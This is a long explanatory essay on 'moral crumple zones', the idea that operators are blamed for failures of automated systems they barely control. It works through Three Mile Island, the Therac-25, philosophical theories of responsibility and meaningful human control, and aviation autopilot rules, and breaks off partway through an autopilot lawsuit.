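# Moral crumple zones: how operators come to be blamed for automated systems they barely control

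## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist who studied automation at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied it to people in a nuclear control room, an airliner's cockpit and the driver's seat of a self-driving car. In each setting, she argued, the public held "a human actor who had limited control" responsible and overlooked others who had as much control or more.

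The term comes from car design. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the moral and sometimes the legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. The technology's reputation is undamaged, and people go on thinking of the machine as sound and the human as its faulty part. A moral crumple zone therefore protects the system at the operator's expense, the reverse of what a car's crumple zone does for its driver. Elish allows that a person may end up in this role by accident, though engineers build a car's crumple zone on purpose.

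An operator here is whoever runs an automated system, monitors it or approves its actions, such as a pilot, a safety driver in a test car, or a clerk who signs off a program's recommendations. People often describe operators by their place in a "loop" of decision and action. Someone in the loop has to approve each decision before the system carries it out. In 2015, for example, Tesla proposed that a car in autonomous mode would change lanes only after the driver had clicked the turn signal. Someone on the loop watches the system and can step in, as a pilot can while the autopilot flies, but doesn't approve decisions in advance. Someone out of the loop neither approves decisions nor supervises the system. Many writers, including Elish, use "human in the loop" more loosely, for almost any arrangement in which a person supervises a machine.

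A handoff is the return of control from the automated system to the human, often at short notice and often because the automation has met something it cannot deal with. The operator, who until then has only been watching, has to work out what is happening while also responding to it. Elish points to decades of research showing that people do this poorly, and she notes that Google's self-driving car project changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem. Asking an operator to approve a system's actions does not guarantee control either, so having a human in the loop is weak evidence that the human was in charge. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them, and warn that this erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

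### From liability sponge to crumple zone

Elish worked out much of the idea with Tim Hwang, her colleague at Data & Society, shortly before it had a name. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of aircraft autopilots and car cruise control to see who was held responsible for failures once machines took over part of the work. They found that responsibility had mostly stayed with the pilot or driver rather than moving to the people who designed the machines.

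In a 1969 New Jersey case, Milton Packin contested a speeding ticket by arguing that the cruise control, not he, had been operating the car. The court rejected this argument, holding that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still driving and cannot avoid a legal duty by delegating it to a machine. This seems right for cruise control, which only holds a speed that the driver has picked. Elish and Hwang worried about courts applying the same rule to systems that change course by themselves, in ways an ordinary owner cannot predict.

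They called the operator a "liability sponge", someone who soaks up the liability for actions spread across a whole system. They suggested two reasons why this happens, though explaining it was not their aim. One is that a finding of pilot error is convenient for everyone except the pilot, and airlines and manufacturers have much more power than a flight crew. The other is that people tend to overrate machines and underrate humans.

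The term "moral crumple zone" followed a year later, when Elish presented a paper under that title on 1 April 2016 at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics. The announcement, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, uses both the sponge and the crumple zone as images. The crumple zone adds the idea that absorbing blame protects someone or something else, which raises the question of who or what benefits when the operator is blamed.

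Elish also changed her wording on intention. In the conference announcement, the human may become a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. By June, in *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), a Slate essay for general readers, the component simply bears the brunt, and she kept that version in 2019. The later wording is more defensible because it covers cases in which nobody planned for the human to take the blame. The talk used examples from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. The 2019 article replaced warfare with self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

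### Three Mile Island

The first case in the article is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two circuits of water. Primary water absorbed heat from the core and transferred it, through thousands of small tubes, to secondary water, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. Water had to keep moving in both circuits, because if the primary water could not carry the heat away, the core would overheat and melt.

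At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe in the equipment that purified the secondary water accidentally cut off the flow of the whole secondary circuit. As designed, the automation shut down the reactor and the turbine and, within seconds, started an auxiliary water supply. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, also as planned, but it jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The auxiliary supply could not make up the loss because someone had mistakenly left valves shut after a routine test two days earlier.

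The people in the control room had little chance of seeing this. According to Elish, no indicator there showed the position of the shut valves, and no instrument directly measured the cooling water level. The operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. With several alarms going at once, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps that the automation had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted. No deaths were directly attributable to the accident.

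Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page story under the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report began by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they could not tell what was going on in the reactor. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control, and that nuclear control rooms in general were often badly designed.

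About four months after the accident, Time's story *Human error is to blame* gave the same verdict in its title. It covered a report by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, was meanwhile showing visitors a film that blamed the accident on a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. Time called this glib and said the film might now need editing. This complicates Elish's picture somewhat, since the company named several causes while the press preferred to emphasize human error. A utility has to answer for its own staff, so Metropolitan Edison may well have been happier to mention equipment that another firm had built.

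President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today reported the commission's conclusion that the major cause of the accident was "people-related problems and not equipment problems", and that inappropriate action by the operators was the main thing that turned an incident into a serious accident. But the magazine also reported that the commission did not hold the operators entirely to blame. The commission described a prevailing "mindset" at the plant and problems throughout the system, and one of its central recommendations was to pay more attention to how control rooms present information to operators. Elish nonetheless singles out a passage near the start of the commission's report, which says the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

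"People-related problems" can include those caused by managers, instrument designers and regulators as well as operators. Elish observes that when someone invokes human error, they generally mean the operator's error and not the designer's. Including these other people changes the story of Three Mile Island. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the clogged pipe and chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also directed workers to cut corners when testing valves and recording the tests, to save time and money. An official at the regulator thought that nuclear plants in general neglected valve maintenance and that the rules on it were too weak.

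Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. She objects that the people with the least information ended up with most of the blame. The crumple zone she describes appears mainly in press coverage and popular memory, since expert accounts moved away from blaming the operators fairly soon. In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow treated Three Mile Island as a "normal accident", the kind that a complex system with tightly linked parts will produce sooner or later. Yet in 1999 the journalist Mike Gray still said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. That may well be true, but it leaves out why they shut them off.

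### The Therac-25 and the conditions for a crumple zone

Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. As she describes it, a technician would rapidly type an incorrect series of commands. The machine then released radiation but displayed an error indicating that the patient had received no dose, so the technician gave another. The cause was a software error. Numerous lawsuits were filed against the manufacturer, and in June 1986 the *New York Times* ran a headline attributing a patient's death to a "Computer Mistake".

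The technician in this case also made a mistake, typing the wrong thing, and then, misled by a display, took a further step that did harm. The control-room staff at Three Mile Island went wrong in a similar way. Elish finds three differences that might explain why the company was blamed in this case and the operators were blamed at Three Mile Island. She treats these differences as conditions under which moral crumple zones are likely to form.

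Moral crumple zones tend to take shape immediately after a highly publicised accident, when reporters want a cause and investigators are still looking for it. By contrast, the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, after months of inquiry, investigators had already placed the fault with the manufacturer.

The operator's position also matters. The Therac-25 technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients said they felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or the authority to fix it. Operators in that position are open to blame afterwards, because someone who saw the alarms and then made a mistake looks like someone who could have responded correctly.

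The remaining condition is that the system performed as designed. The Therac-25 did not, and an obvious defect gives people something other than the operator to blame. When the technology has met its specification, people looking for a fault will find it only in the operator. Elish sees this in how regulators certify autopilots and in the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009.

This last condition fits Three Mile Island only loosely, because a relief valve that jams open has not performed as designed. Elish presumably means that the system as a whole performed as designed, since the automation responded to the shutdown as planned and the fault lay in the plan, which gave the operators poor instruments. But one could say something similar of the Therac-25, whose software ran exactly as its programmers had written it. The difference is probably that people recognise a programming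 error as a defect much more easily than a badly designed control room.

The comparison is also limited as evidence because the two accidents differ in all three respects at once. It cannot show which of the three matters, or whether all are necessary. The accidents also differ in other ways. For example, the people harmed by the Therac-25 were identifiable patients with an obvious company to sue. The conditions are therefore best read as reasonable guesses about where to look.

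### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

Elish uses the metaphor to describe a structural feature of automated systems, which deflect responsibility from the technology to the nearest person. She said in Slate in 2016 that the metaphor "isn't just about scapegoating", and she repeated the point in 2019.

A moral crumple zone is a position that exists before anything goes wrong, whereas scapegoating is usually something people do, more or less knowingly, to a particular person afterwards. If a different crew had been in the control room at Three Mile Island, with the same instruments and the same shut valves, they would probably have been blamed too. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. A reporter can describe an operator's mistake accurately, and an official can apply the rules correctly, and the operator can still end up with nearly all the blame. A scapegoat is typically innocent,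 but an operator in a moral crumple zone doesn't have to be. The two can coincide when a company sees that its operator is a convenient person to blame and takes advantage.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, and philosophers have worried that machines that act on their own will produce such harms. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, one person gets too much of the blame. The two ideas are still related. Elish starts from work by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: the number of people involved in making them, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms that own software without accepting liability for it. Elish argues that operators absorb the responsibility when these gaps open, but she does not claim to explain why they open.

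Nissenbaum's gaps differ slightly from the philosophers' gaps. When many people build a machine, some of them may be responsible but hard to identify. The Therac-25 is one of her examples: the manufacturer took the blame as a company, while the number of programmers and executives involved hid what each had done. Elish and Hwang went further and held that there is always a human actor behind a computational one, so the real task is to find the network of people responsible. If they are right, a moral crumple zone only ever fills an apparent responsibility gap, which appears because the designers and managers are out of sight.

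Blaming the machine, like blaming the operator, can divert attention from the people who designed and deployed it. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that attributing a failure to "autonomous behavior" ends the inquiry without identifying anyone responsible. People set the system's objectives, gave it permission to act, and decided to deploy it.

### What Elish's cases can support

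Elish writes about cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and expressly leaves theories of legal liability aside, although her definition mentions both moral and legal responsibility. Public blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. For example, a court may find against a manufacturer while the public remembers a careless driver. Elish does expect perceptions to influence the law through press coverage and official accident reports, and she suggests that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. Both ideas are plausible, but she does not test either.

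Her method also can't show how common the pattern is, though a few well-described cases can show that it occurs and suggest how. She picked two famous accidents that illustrate the pattern and one that does not. She quotes headlines without counting them, so we can't tell from her article whether the *Los Angeles Times* was typical of the coverage in 1979, let alone how often operators of automated systems take blame that belongs elsewhere.

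Elish sometimes stretches the term beyond operators. In 2015, Google reported that its self-driving test cars had been in twelve accidents and attributed all of them to human drivers. Ten were rear-end collisions. In Slate, Elish wondered whether the Google car drove so cautiously that the drivers behind it misjudged what it would do, which would put those drivers in the moral crumple zone. They may have misjudged it, but she had no analysis of the crashes, and the drivers were not running, monitoring or approving the automated system. The concept is clearer if it covers only people who had some official part in controlling the system.

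Calling an operator a moral crumple zone implies that people have misattributed responsibility. To say that, one needs an independent judgement of how much control the operator had. The cases do not supply that judgement, and it depends on what one counts as part of the system. Elish asks where the engineer's agency ends and the operator's begins, and leaves the question open.

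## How the boundary of the controlling mechanism decides who seems to be in control

Some philosophers of free will judge whether a person was in control of an action by asking whether the process that actually produced it, which they call the mechanism, could respond to reasons. After an accident, an investigator can draw a narrow boundary around this mechanism, so that it includes only the operator's own perception and choice, or a wide one that also includes the machine, its interface and the decisions of the people who designed and deployed it. Elish doesn't use this vocabulary, so reading her idea of the moral crumple zone this way is a reconstruction, but it helps explain how two people can agree on the facts of an accident and disagree about who was in control.

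### Guidance control

The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which argues that moral responsibility rests on "guidance control". A person has guidance control when the mechanism behind an action is their own and responds appropriately to reasons. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) explains that "mechanism" means roughly "way". Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and acting because a surgeon is secretly stimulating your brain is another.

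Fischer illustrates guidance control with a car whose steering has a hidden fault. The driver turns the wheel to the right, and the car goes right as usual. If he had tried to go left, the fault would have sent the car right anyway. He couldn't have taken the car anywhere else, but he still guided it, and Fischer thinks this is all the control that moral responsibility requires. So on this theory, an operator can't excuse herself just by showing that the outcome was bound to happen, because her responsibility depends on how it actually came about.

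To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep the kind of mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. We ask whether this person, deliberating in the same way, would have acted differently if there had been a strong reason to. For Fischer and Ravizza, a "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism must recognise reasons fairly reliably, but it only has to act on them in some of the imagined situations.

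That second requirement is easy to meet, as an exchange with the philosopher Alfred Mele showed. He described Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if his house caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home. They believe that a mechanism that can react to one good reason can also react to others, including the wedding. But they would not call him blameworthy, which they treat as a separate judgement.

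A mechanism becomes someone's own when he takes responsibility for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the condition: he has to see that his decisions affect the world and that other people may react to him morally because of this, and he needs good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that he is relying on a random device, so he can't blame the coin. Fischer and Ravizza contrast this with the case of Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted a strong urge to hit her friend. Fischer and Ravizza don't hold her responsible for giving in to the urge because it isn't her own, even though she could resist it for a good enough reason.

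All of these verdicts depend on what counts as the mechanism. When the philosopher Michael Bratman pressed Fischer and Ravizza on this, they conceded: "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They go by what seems natural, try to be consistent, and invite readers to check whether they have been. This is good enough for their own examples, which usually contrast normal deliberation with tampering with someone's brain. It helps much less with an operator at a console, where it is equally natural to describe the mechanism as "her judgement" or as "her judgement after forty minutes of watching nothing happen".

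### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's theory mostly concerns what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied it to systems made up of people and machines. Campaigners and governments had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but nobody had explained in detail what the phrase meant. The two philosophers argue that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee such control. That person may affect one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally. She may lack information and options, as when her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. She may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do.

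They propose two necessary conditions instead. The tracking condition adapts the requirement of reasons-responsiveness. It requires a system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons and facts, so that the behaviour would change if they did. In one of their examples, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got its test pictures right, but it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can therefore have a perfect record without tracking anything that people care about.

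For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under human control even if it follows the reasons of designers, legislators or others rather than the operator's. Those reasons may also be bad ones.

The tracing condition replaces ownership. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, and to understand that others may fairly hold him responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

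With machines, responsibility may trace back to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips this check and later finds that the system prevents him from doing so, he may be responsible for the collision. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the pilot did his part, the responsibility may belong to one of them.

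The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap here, even though everyone meant well and somebody knew each relevant fact.

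Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They distinguish reasons by their closeness to the car's behaviour. The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home safely is a distal one. Judged only by proximal reasons, the driver of such a car seems to be in control, because the car brakes when she brakes and gives her back the steering when she touches the wheel.

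A driver who lets the automation steer still intends to arrive safely. If the car can't detect an obstacle, and can't detect that the driver is unfit to intervene, it isn't responding to that intention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap. Their remedy is more automation, for example a car that slows down and stops in the emergency lane when the driver ignores warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, because a car can respond to the driver's intentions even when the driver isn't steering.

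Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the distinction between proximal and distal reasons to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They stress that a system can follow every proximal reason perfectly and still fail to follow the distal ones.

Choosing which reasons are relevant therefore affects who seems to be in control in much the same way as choosing what belongs to the mechanism. Someone who has already decided that the relevant reasons are the driver's momentary intentions will find the driver in control. The tracking condition can't settle this choice, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different values will make it differently. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the condition is ambiguous as it stands and runs into difficulty when used to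 attribute responsibility. It is probably safer to use the condition to diagnose what went wrong with a system, and to ask separately who should be held responsible.

### A monitor with two seconds to act

Suppose a company runs driverless carts across a freight yard where people also walk. An operator watches the carts on a screen and can stop any of them with a button. After forty uneventful minutes, the screen shows a warning that a cart is heading for a worker. It will hit him in two seconds. After such a long quiet period, the operator needs four seconds to find the right part of the screen, understand the warning and press the button, so the cart hits the worker first. A fresh person who was expecting a warning could have stopped the cart in one and a half seconds. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured the same quantities in real operators.

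The company's investigator might take the controlling mechanism to be an alert human's judgement. He would then hold that mechanism fixed and vary the reasons to press the button. An alert person would have let the cart run over an empty box but, because a man was in the way, would have pressed the button with half a second to spare. The mechanism therefore responds to reasons, and it seems to be the monitor's own because she took the job knowing what the button was for. On this description she had guidance control and failed to use it, so the investigator would probably write that she was inattentive.

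Another investigator might take the mechanism to be this human in this role, after forty quiet minutes and with two seconds to respond. However strong the reason to stop the cart, even if five workers or her brother were in its path, the monitor would press the button two seconds too late. She recognises the reason and acts on it, but too late to affect the cart, so she wasn't in control of it. Nor can the cart be responsible, at least if *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is right that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Nobody else is inside the boundary, so no one was in control, and the injury falls into a responsibility gap.

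The verdict on the monitor depends on whether the length of the warning belongs to the mechanism or to the circumstances, and Fischer and Ravizza have no rule that settles this. If it belongs to the circumstances, it should vary along with the reasons. With a six-second warning, the monitor would have stopped the cart, so she would resemble Fred, whom Fischer and Ravizza hold responsible because he can react to some reasons. But it makes more sense to hold the length of the warning fixed, because more time changes what she is able to do without giving her a better reason to press the button.

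Another investigator includes in the mechanism the carts, the warning software, the shift pattern and the people who chose them. She finds that the warning appears when a cart is ten metres from an obstacle and that the carts travel at five metres per second, so the monitor had two seconds to react. At two metres per second, the monitor would have had five seconds. The yard's manager could have set that speed limit, made the carts brake automatically at the warning, or relieved the monitor every fifteen minutes. Given a strong reason, such as a near miss the week before, a competent manager would have done at least one of these things. The whole system therefore does respond to reasons, but over weeks instead of seconds, and through the people who set up the monitor's role.

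This last result is a little too easy to reach, because almost any mechanism will respond to reasons if it includes enough people and enough time. A wide boundary therefore can't show by itself that the manager is responsible. The case against her is that she could weigh the reasons herself, and that she knew or could have found out how much warning the monitor would get. If the engineers had told her the monitor would get ten seconds, the case would look quite different.

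A "mechanism" that contains a manager, a monitor and a cart is also odd, since it doesn't seem to belong to anybody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers who think that the mind extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings, but the argument doesn't really need this. One can ask Fischer and Ravizza's question separately about the monitor when the warning appeared, the manager when she chose the speed, and the engineer when he chose ten metres. In practice, drawing a wide boundary just means asking the question about more people and at earlier times.

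The investigators who looked only at the operator reached opposite conclusions, so a narrow boundary isn't enough to create a moral crumple zone. The operator is blamed only if the investigator also credits her with abilities she didn't have. If he keeps the same boundary but describes her abilities accurately, the result is a responsibility gap. Crumple zones may form partly because an investigator who looks only at the operator must blame either her or no one, and blaming no one is hard to defend to an injured man's family.

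Elish comes close to this in her account of Three Mile Island, where she writes of a "mismatch" between the control the operators had and the control people imagined they had. The operators lacked information more than time. Ordinary judgement is reasons-responsive in general, so a strict reader of Fischer and Ravizza might say that the operators had guidance control when they shut off the pumps. But Fischer holds that responsibility also requires appropriate knowledge, and the operators have a good case for being excused on that ground. Investigators can idealise what an operator knew as well as how quickly she could act.

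### When a signature stands in for understanding

The tracing condition can easily expose operators to blame, even though it should protect them by sending investigators back through a system's history to look for someone who understood it. Suppose the monitor had a twenty-minute briefing on her first day. She learned that the carts sometimes fail to notice people, and she signed a form saying she understood this and accepted responsibility for stopping the carts. An investigator looking for a person with both kinds of understanding may well end his search at this form, because it seems to identify one.

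The form shows that somebody told her about the carts and that she agreed to watch them, but not that she knew the warning would come two seconds before a collision or that she would need four. People generally don't know how slow they will be after forty minutes of boredom, and they won't learn this from a briefing on how the carts work. The condition makes it easier to mistake the form for proof that she knew, because it only requires someone to be "in the position to understand". A company can argue that anyone who sat through the briefing was in that position.

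Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognize this problem in the case of military commanders. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war on that battlefield, whether anyone could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its human monitors had trained. A procedure may require the general to assess all of this, but that does not mean the general can. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the same problem with cars. The manufacturer knows the limits of the automation, or of the people who will supervise it, and has drivers accept terms and conditions that make them responsible. The driver knows that she is responsible but badly overestimates the car, her own ability to take over, or both.

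Better evidence of understanding would come from asking the monitor, before the accident, how much warning she expected and what she would do with it, or from running surprise drills during quiet shifts. Baum and colleagues distinguish a role that someone actually occupies from one that an organisation has only assigned to her on paper, and a signature is evidence of the assignment.

Even if the monitor had known both figures, she would not have been in control. She would have been like a sailor in one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, who knows that his rudder is broken through no fault of his own. He has no control over where the boat goes, however well he understands why it goes there. The knowledge could have given her a reason to complain to the manager or refuse the shift, but a fair investigator would ask whether she could afford to do either.

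### Careless operators and diluted blame

Drawing the boundary widely risks excusing everyone. Every operator works with equipment that somebody else designed, on a schedule that somebody else wrote. If that excuses them, then no pilot, driver or monitor is ever at fault, and they have less reason to be careful. Everyone above them can use the same excuse. The manager can point to her budget, and the directors who set it can point to their shareholders.

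The worry is unjustified because the operator stays inside the wider boundary, and the question about her is the same as before. Suppose the monitor had been watching a film on her phone and needed eight seconds to react to a warning that came six seconds before the collision. An attentive monitor would have needed four seconds and would have stopped the cart. The distracted monitor could have put her phone away at any time, and she knew why she should. If we describe her abilities accurately, she is responsible for the injury, whatever the manager did or failed to do.

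It is harder to judge her if she had been watching the film and the warning came two seconds before the collision, as in the original case. The company could fairly discipline her for neglecting her job. But even the most conscientious monitor would have been too late to prevent the collision, so blaming her for the man's injury would still be a mistake. An accident can reveal carelessness that made no difference to the outcome but makes the operator look like the cause.

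Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave operators with duties that begin before the emergency. They think that anyone who uses such a system must check whether it will let her do what she ought to do. If the monitor had seen three near misses in a month and told nobody, she would bear some of the responsibility even if she could do nothing during the emergency. She can only have this duty if she is able to check the system, which is why they add that designers must not make checking impossible or unduly difficult. A monitor can't check the timing of the warnings, for example, if she has no access to it.

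We can also ask whether the manager and each of the directors knew about the danger or could have found out, and whether they could have done something about it. The answer will be no for most shareholders and possibly for most directors. Some cases will be hard to decide, but narrowing the boundary to the operator means that nobody examines them.

Baum and colleagues would be stricter with whoever delegates work to an AI agent and sets the terms on which it acts. They argue that this person should answer for the results regardless of fault, because he had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. By this standard, the freight yard manager would have to answer for the injury even if she had been reasonably careful. That seems fair if answering means giving the injured man an explanation, but much harsher if it means taking the blame.

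Holding the monitor, the manager and the engineer all responsible often doesn't reduce each one's responsibility to a third. The complaint about dilution treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so that whatever one person takes on relieves the others. Suppose two nurses each have to check a dose independently, and neither does. If the patient dies, the second nurse's neglect doesn't halve the first nurse's responsibility, because either of them could have prevented the death alone.

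Finding one cause of an accident doesn't diminish the others either. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the freight yard, one such set contains the ten-metre warning distance, the speed of the carts, the man in the way and the monitor's four-second reaction. If the carts had been slow enough, the other conditions would not have produced the collision, so the carts' speed was a cause. By the same test, the warning distance was also a cause.

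Some consequences of responsibility do come in fixed amounts. If the worker's losses are $100,000, every dollar the company pays is one the monitor doesn't have to pay. People may also behave as if blame were limited, and feel less responsible when they know others share the job. Whether they do is a question for psychologists, but it would be a problem for accountability even if the philosophy is sound.

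The tracing condition guards against a finding of "systemic failure" that names no one, which would be the worst kind of dilution of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that at least one person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. They want that person in place before anything goes wrong, because that person can prevent it.

### When blame is misattributed

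Porter and colleagues separate four things that people mean when they call someone responsible: that the person was a cause of what happened, had a task or duty connected with it, is legally liable for it, or is morally responsible for it. Much misplaced blame comes from confusing these meanings. For example, because it was the monitor's job to stop the carts and a cart hit someone, the injury can seem to be morally her fault.

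A monitor who doesn't do what her role requires isn't necessarily at fault, because the role may have been impossible. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, compatible with the person's other duties, and achievable given her abilities and support. Their example of an unachievable role is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. Expecting the monitor to stop a cart within two seconds, after forty minutes in which nothing happened, is also unachievable, so the fault lay in the role and with whoever gave it to her.

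People can therefore be wrong to blame an operator because she could not have done what they blame her for not doing. This is the clearest kind of moral crumple zone. To identify it, an investigator needs to know how much time and information she had, and what an ordinary, trained and attentive person could have done with them in that job on that day. How an ideal operator would have performed is irrelevant, although people often use that standard in hindsight. The investigator can show that the blame is misplaced without knowing who else was responsible.

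An operator who had some control and made a real mistake can also get too much of the blame, while other people who had as much control or more escape attention. That describes Three Mile Island better. This error is harder to prove, because it requires comparing the operator with managers and engineers who acted months or years earlier and whose decisions may have left little trace. There is no exact way to make that comparison, and it can't be made at all if the investigation covers only the last few seconds and the person at the controls.

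## Aviation: pilots, autopilots and Air France Flight 447

### The rules that put the pilot in charge

American law assigns responsibility for a flight in advance. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The regulation, listed in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, also lets the pilot break other flight rules in an emergency, as far as the emergency requires. Elish notes that the sentence on responsibility has stayed the same for decades, while automation has taken over most of the flying.

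The regulation makes sense as a rule about authority, because somebody on board has to be able to refuse when a controller or an airline manager asks for something dangerous. But a pilot can have full authority over an aircraft without knowing what it is doing or having time to change it, and the regulation still makes the pilot responsible.

How much time a pilot gets to correct an autopilot malfunction depends partly on how regulators certify autopilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for small aircraft is in its *Systems and Equipment Guide for Certification of Part 23 Airplanes and Airships* (2011). As Elish and Hwang report it, an autopilot that malfunctions can still pass if the aircraft stays safe when the pilot waits a set time before correcting the problem. The wait is three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish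 and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

The delay is measured from when the pilot recognises the malfunction, so the time it takes to notice doesn't count. The FAA had used similar figures for airliners in 1968. It called the delays reasonable as long as they were measured from recognition, and noted that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The standard therefore assumes that a pilot is watching closely, although people's attention tends to drift when they have little to do.

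Elish writes that regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of software, but in use it is one part of a system that includes the pilots and their instruments. No certificate covers how the pilots and the automation interact. If that interaction goes wrong but the autopilot handed over control as specified, she argues, the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned.

She overstates this in one respect, because regulators do look at the interaction between human and machine. The guidance she cites covers light and commuter aircraft, not airliners like Flight 447's Airbus A330. For airliners, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) has a chapter on controls, indications and alerts, including the human-machine interface, and other parts on autopilot disengagement and icing. That edition appeared after the accident, though the FAA described its changes as minor.

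Aircraft certification rules make a large assumption about how pilots will respond when something goes wrong. Under the FAA's *Part 25 Airworthiness Standards*, an airliner's autopilot must not create dangerous deviations in the flight path even when it malfunctions, on the assumption "that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, found a similar assumption when it examined Flight 447. Certification assumes that a crew has ordinary skills and appropriate training, but nobody had defined a method for checking whether a training programme was appropriate. A regulator can therefore approve an aircraft's alarms without establishing that its pilots will respond to them as expected. This is a more modest version of Elish's point, and I think a stronger one.

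### Autopilots in court

Elish and Hwang traced American lawsuits over autopilots back to the 1950s. They concluded that the pilot, and usually the airline too, is responsible whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it wrongly or acts on false information from it.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while trying to land in the turbulent wake of a large jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for giving the pilot bad instructions. According to Elish and Hwang, the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence, and for misusing other instruments. Six years earlier, a court had ruled that Milton Packin, the New Jersey driver, couldn't pass responsibility to his cruise control. The two rulings are consistent, even though the pilot was faulted for not using automation, because in each case the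 person chose whether to use the device and had time to choose.

In one passenger's lawsuit, a court looked well beyond the pilots' actions. In March 1961, an American Airlines flight from Los Angeles was levelling off near 27,000 feet when the autopilot pushed the nose down. The copilot switched it off immediately, but the sudden movement had already thrown the passenger, Marion Nelson, about and injured her. The autopilot had given trouble the day before, and mechanics had replaced one of its components as a precaution.

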